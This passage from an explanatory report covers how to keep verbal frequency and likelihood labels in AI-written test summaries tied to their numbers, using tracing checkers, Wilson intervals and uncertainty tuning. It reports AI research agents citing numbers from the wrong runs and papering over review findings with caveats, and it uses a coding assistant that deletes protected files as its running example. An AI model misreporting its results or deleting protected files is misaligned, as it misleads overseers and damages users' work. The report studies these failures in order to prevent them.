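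2. Pair each label with its number, using two annotators who don't know which model wrote the text. Trace each number to the run that produced it. Wrong numbers go into a separate count, because no label can rescue them. If a model does the extraction, keep its exact version, prompt and settings, and the passage in which it found each number, as *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* recommends.

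3. Choose the scales in advance. If the writer had instructions to use a particular scale, score the labels on that one. If not, use membership functions from a survey of similar readers. Someone who picks the scale after seeing the results can make 15% "very unlikely" either right or wrong.

4. Run the paired tests with at least ten repetitions of each prompt, and include some pairs in which nothing changes. These show how much the labels vary by chance.

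5. Recruit readers from the people who will use the summaries, and divide them at random into three groups. One sees the prose with labels, one sees the same prose with the number in brackets, and one sees the number alone. The experiments on intelligence and climate reports lacked the third group. No reader should see the same result twice in different words.

6. Ask each reader for a lowest, best and highest estimate, and let them type decimals or "1 in 5,000" instead of using a slider with whole percentages. Some people will enter the three values in the wrong order. Wintle and colleagues changed 437 values to put such answers in a logical order, and a rule for this should exist before the data arrive. For a word like "unlikely", about 50 readers per version give a median that is accurate to within roughly 4 points. Words with a wider spread, such as "possible", need more.

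7. Publish the share of overstated labels and the share of understated ones separately, with the typical and the largest miss for each. An average of signed distances can be close to zero for a model that is 20 points too high half of the time and 20 points too low the other half. Likelihood, frequency, size and severity labels also need separate results, because a model may handle one kind well and another badly. The annotators' agreement, the readers' middle 50% and the full list of labels and numbers should accompany the results, so that someone who prefers a different scale can score the same sentences again.

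## Ways to keep the label tied to the number

A company that finds mismatches in its summaries can act when a number leaves the results file, when someone picks the word, when the sentence reaches the reader, or when a developer trains the model. Starting with the number makes sense because the later remedies all take it as given.

### Trace the number to its run

Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in agents' papers were real values taken from the wrong place. One paper gave its proposed method the score of the baseline it was meant to beat. Another reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching value was in a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

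To catch such errors, the researchers built a checker that uses no language model. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts each number from the paper, together with the nearby words or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. It searches the agent's result files for values that round to that number, so that 8.04% matches a stored 0.0804.
3. It scores how many words the claim shares with the stored value's own label.
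4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. It certifies the claim only if the real number scores at least 0.12 and beats every decoy.

If $C$ is the set of content words around the claim and $E$ is the set of words that label the stored value, the score is

$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Suppose the coding assistant's summary says that the new model deleted protected files in 0.83% of runs. The claim has six content words ("new", "model", "deleted", "protected", "files" and "runs"). A stored value labelled "new model deleted files rate" shares four of them and scores 0.62. If the only 0.83% in the results were labelled "old model deleted files rate", it would still score 0.43, well above the threshold. Word overlap is therefore good at rejecting timer readings and settings, but weaker at distinguishing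 two results with almost the same name.

Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims the checker certified, or 92%, but it certified only about a quarter of all claims. Most of the rest were also fine, since the annotators traced an estimated 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another. A person therefore needs to check the uncertified numbers, because deleting them all would remove more good numbers than bad ones.

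The checker also skips whole numbers, because most of them are counts, years or indices, so it would check "0.83%" but not "5 of 600". For a report built on counts, it is easier to have the testing script save each count under a descriptive name and fill in the report from those saved values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that most of the errors they saw would disappear if reports pulled their figures straight from the saved results. A writer could still insert the wrong field, and tracing a figure to its source can't establish whether the experiment was sound.

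### Let code choose the word

Once the number is right, a short program can choose the label and leave the rest of the sentence to the model. The following procedure is a proposal:

1. Before the test, the company declares a scale and a unit, such as the EU's side-effect terms applied to runs.
2. Code reads the number of failures and the number of runs from the results file, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate.
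3. Code finds every band that the interval touches.
4. If the interval touches one band, code uses that label. If it touches two, code gives both. If it touches more, code gives only an upper limit, such as "uncommon or rarer".
5. The model writes a sentence with a placeholder for the label. Code fills it in, and rejects the draft if the placeholder is missing or the model has added a frequency word of its own.

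The interval needs some care when failures are few. The textbook formula takes the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and after a test with no failures it gives an interval of zero width. The *Wilson interval* avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of runs and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 5 failures in 600 runs, $\hat p$ is 0.00833 and the formula becomes

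$$\frac{0.01153\pm 0.00795}{1.0064}$$

The interval runs from 0.36% to 1.9%. The more conservative Clopper–Pearson method puts the lower end nearer 0.3%, which doesn't change the label.

| Failures | Rate | 95% Wilson interval | Label from the EU scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 600 | 0% | 0–0.64% | "uncommon or rarer" |
| 5 of 600 (new model) | 0.83% | 0.36–1.9% | "uncommon or common" |
| 10 of 600 (old model) | 1.7% | 0.91–3.0% | "uncommon or common" |
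| 30 of 600 | 5.0% | 3.5–7.0% | "common" |

The rule's main benefit is that it gives the old and new models the same label, because labels based on the measured rates alone would suggest a clearer improvement than the test showed. The new model would need about 13,700 runs at the same failure rate before the whole interval fell below 1% and its label could be just "uncommon".

"Uncommon or common" is an awkward phrase, so a safety team might prefer to use only the label for the worse end of the interval, which would make both models' failures "common". This rule is simple and cautious, but it overstates the new model's measured rate, and it will make a product with a small test look worse than an equally good product with a large one. A company that chooses this rule should say so next to the scale.

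A scale with nested bands, such as the IPCC's, rarely needs a rule for ranges that straddle two bands, because code can pick the narrowest band that contains the whole range. A forecast with a plausible range of 70–93% then becomes "likely", although this makes the label vaguer.

The closest test of this division of labour looked at models' confidence in their own answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first trained models to give a numerical confidence for each sentence. A fixed mapping then turned each number into a few candidate phrases, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, worked a suitable one into the text. The researchers scored how well the stated confidence matched the confidence implied by repeated answers, with 1 as a perfect match. When words replaced the numbers,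 the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B and stayed at 0.83 for Qwen3 8B.

So a model can put supplied words into sentences without losing much on average. But Liu and colleagues wanted varied, natural phrasing, so they let the second model choose among candidates. Varied wording is a drawback in a test report because a reader who sees "uncommon" in March and "infrequent" in April may think something changed. Having code supply a single label avoids this.

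The program can't prevent every mismatch. A model can still write "fortunately, such failures are uncommon", which adds reassurance to the measurement. Hiding the value from the model until it has written the sentence prevents it from slanting the wording to suit the result, but also from explaining what the result means. The program also can't choose a sensible unit, and a label that is right per run may be badly wrong per developer.

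The biggest weakness of using code to assign labels is that readers may not know the scale. The statin patients who read "common" took it to mean 34% on average, and a program that applied the EU's definition correctly would have given them the same word. Code can ensure that every label fits its number on the scale without making readers any better at inferring the number from the label.

### Print the count beside the word

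Readers don't need to know the scale if the sentence includes the number. Printing the official range in brackets roughly doubled the overlap between readers' interpretations and the American intelligence scale. A definition elsewhere in the document is a poor substitute. Wintle and colleagues mention that participants in an earlier experiment on climate reports followed the link to the table of definitions only one time in eight.

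For measured results, a writer can do better than the band. The EU's "uncommon" covers everything from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold range, while the results file contains the actual count. A full version for the manager might read:

> In testing, the new model deleted a protected file in 5 of 600 runs (0.83%, plausible range 0.36–1.9%). The old model did so in 10 of 600.

This sentence doesn't need the label "uncommon". The number of runs shows how much testing there was, the range shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from 0.83%, and the old model's count gives the manager a comparison. When the range spans two bands, leaving out the label is usually better than printing both.

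Two results written in this form are easy to read, but a paragraph with twelve would be tiring. The writer can put all the results in a table and discuss only the few that affect the decision, with at least the count beside each label. A one-word label is still useful in a long list that someone has to sort quickly, such as 300 faults waiting for repair, provided the number is in the next column.

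The other common objection is false precision. Organisations often prefer words because numbers can give what Wintle and colleagues call an "illusion of rigor". This is a fair complaint when an analyst feels that a coup is fairly likely and writes "73%", but a weak one when the figure is "5 of 600", which is just the script's count. The writer can avoid most of the remaining false precision by rounding, since "0.8333%" implies far more knowledge than 600 runs can provide.

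The range of 0.36–1.9% accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the 600 tasks were easier than customers' projects or that the script missed some deletions. A narrow range from an unrepresentative test may mislead readers more than a vague word would, because it seems to account for all the uncertainty. The word "uncommon" would have the same problem, though it would be harder to notice. The writer can avoid this by describing the test in the same sentence ("in 600 test tasks, mostly small projects") and keeping any claim about customers separate.

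### Check the draft a second time

A second pass over the finished draft compares each label with its number. Code can do this for words on a declared scale once they are found, but a search for "rare" and "common" will miss "hardly ever" and "a handful of". A language model is better at finding such phrases, so it makes sense to have a model list every label and its number, then have code check each number against the label's band.

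"Substantial" and "sharply" have no numeric band, so the model has to judge when they fit. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give some idea of how far to trust that judgment, although they tested judgments about the sources of numbers, not word choice. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions and evidence as the human annotators. The table compares Claude's verdicts with those of their checker on 129 claims, of which 94 were traceable.

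| Method | Claims accepted | Accepted claims that were traceable | Share of traceable claims it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Checker without a language model | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Both the checker and Claude | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Claude found nearly all the good claims, but on the full sample it also accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that came from the wrong source. These errors are easy to miss because the value exists and the topic fits, and only the run or the metric is wrong. A model that compares labels with numbers could fail in the same way. It could accept "fallen sharply" beside two correct counts even though they came from different sets of tasks.

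The verdict can also depend on which model does the checking. When the researchers had a second AI judge re-grade 30 of the agents' papers, it passed 12 on research integrity, while the benchmark's official judge had passed 6. The two judges used different models and different software, so the researchers couldn't tell which of these caused the gap. They also couldn't say which judge was closer to a human expert. A company that reports "our checker approved 95% of labels" should therefore name the checker and show how its verdicts compare with people's.

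A model that checks the summary may also interpret words the same way the writer does. If both take "unlikely" to mean 30%, the model won't flag the word, even if readers understand it differently. Hiding the number from the model can reduce this risk. The model estimates the failure rate from the prose alone, and code compares the estimate with the recorded rate. A model that sees "rare" next to 0.83% only has to judge whether the pair looks plausible, which is a less strict test. Someone still has to compare the model's estimates with readers' estimates from time to time.

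The checker's main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a company's summaries contain 400 labels, 40 of them wrong, and the checker catches 80% of the wrong labels but also flags 10% of the correct ones. It will flag 32 wrong labels and 36 correct ones. Someone has to read all 68, and may soon stop reading carefully because more than half are false alarms.

A model may also fail to fix a mistake after it has been found. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI agents spend up to six days on research questions from unpublished papers, and told the agents to get AI reviews of their drafts. The reviews included many of the problems that human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. The equivalent in a test summary would be to keep the wrong label, "failures are rare", and add a true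 caveat, "although further testing may be needed". A second pass should therefore require the model to change the label or print the number, and should run again on the revised draft.

### Train the model to match words to numbers

The remedies described so far don't change the model itself. Asking it to be accurate isn't dependable, since one such request made most models' summaries broader. Training is more promising, but the best-developed methods deal with a model's confidence in its own answers.

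*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) proposes *faithful uncertainty tuning*. The method relies on a model's tendency to give different answers to a repeated question when it hasn't learned the answer. The researchers asked a model each of 5,654 trivia questions ten times. They measured the model's confidence in each answer as the share of the other answers that didn't contradict it. They then looked up a phrase for that confidence in a fixed table, added the phrase to the answer, and trained the model on the results. The model learned to produce a suitable phrase when asked only once.

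To score an answer, they subtracted the gap between how decisive it sounded, $D$, and the model's measured confidence, $C$, from 1:

$$F=1-|D-C|$$

For an answer with several claims, the researchers averaged the gaps. They then averaged the scores across ten levels of confidence, so that a model couldn't do well by handling only the easy cases. A score of 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the confidence. OLMo 2 13B, an openly available model, scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training.

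Generating the training data took 15 hours and tuning each model took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor. OLMo's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across three sets of questions. The whole approach is still limited because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will learn to call it "certain".

The method could probably teach a model an organisation's own scale. When Eikema and colleagues replaced the whole vocabulary with other phrases, such as "good chance" and "highly probable", the score was 0.80, about the same as before. But a model will learn a bad table just as easily. Eikema and colleagues' table, for example, uses "certain" for anything above 90% and "impossible" for anything up to 10%. After training, a third of OLMo's answers contained "impossible". If a model applied the same table to the coding assistant's 0.83% failure rate, it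 would describe deletions as impossible.

It isn't clear how well the skill carries over even to other kinds of question. Liu and colleagues write that the gains from faithful uncertainty tuning are largely confined to questions like those used in training, but their own results are more mixed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.69 on the trivia questions and from 0.50 to 0.66 on a hallucination-detection task, but only from 0.61 to 0.63 on maths problems. For Qwen3 8B, average accuracy also fell from 55% to 38%, a much larger loss than Eikema and colleagues found with other models. Liu and colleagues were testing the tuning as a rival to their own method, and they used a revised version of the score.

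Describing external data should be easier in one respect than describing the model's own confidence, because the model is given the number and doesn't have to estimate it. A developer could also generate any amount of training data by writing code that produces random counts and attaches the correct labels. This would give the model practice in choosing the right word, which most of the models tested by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues struggled to do even with exact statistics.

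Combining the two skills is also risky because a model trained to hedge when its confidence is low could carry that hedging into its description of someone else's forecast. If an outside system gives a surprising event an 85% chance, the faithful label is the one for 85%, even if the model itself would give the event a lower probability. Older models already gave lower numbers to a speaker's "likely" when the speaker's claim conflicted with the model's own knowledge. A developer could test for this by giving the model the same 85% for a plausible claim and an implausible one. Eikema and colleagues tested only short factual questions, so their results can't rule out this problem.

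Liu and colleagues' method is easier to adapt because it keeps the number and the wording separate. Its first stage trains the model to state a faithful number, partly by giving more weight to answers for which the model also judged its own performance accurately. A test summary doesn't need that stage, since the results file supplies the number. The second stage, which turns a number into words, doesn't depend on where the number came from.

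When a label has a declared scale, a few lines of code can assign it without error, so a company seems to have little reason to train a model to do it. Training makes more sense for words like "substantial", which have no numerical band, and for long reports in which nobody can put a placeholder in every sentence.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also publish general descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its description, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. The new version has five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model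 knows, does and is uncertain about. The revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). It states that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone it interacts with, should be "calibrated", and should acknowledge its own uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant. It also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. This last standard is the most relevant to labels, because "failures have halved" can be true and still mislead a manager.

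The passages on uncertainty are mainly about what the model itself knows, not how it describes a number from another source. A model can't tell from honesty alone whether to call 0.83% "rare" or "uncommon", and neither could a person who had never seen the scale.

Examples could help with such borderline cases, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases.

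OpenAI's rules let developers who build products on its models give more specific instructions about how an application behaves, within the boundaries OpenAI sets. The company in the running example could therefore name its scale, require the count beside every label, and tell the model what to write when an interval spans two bands. A reviewer can check a draft against those instructions much more easily than against a general request to be honest.
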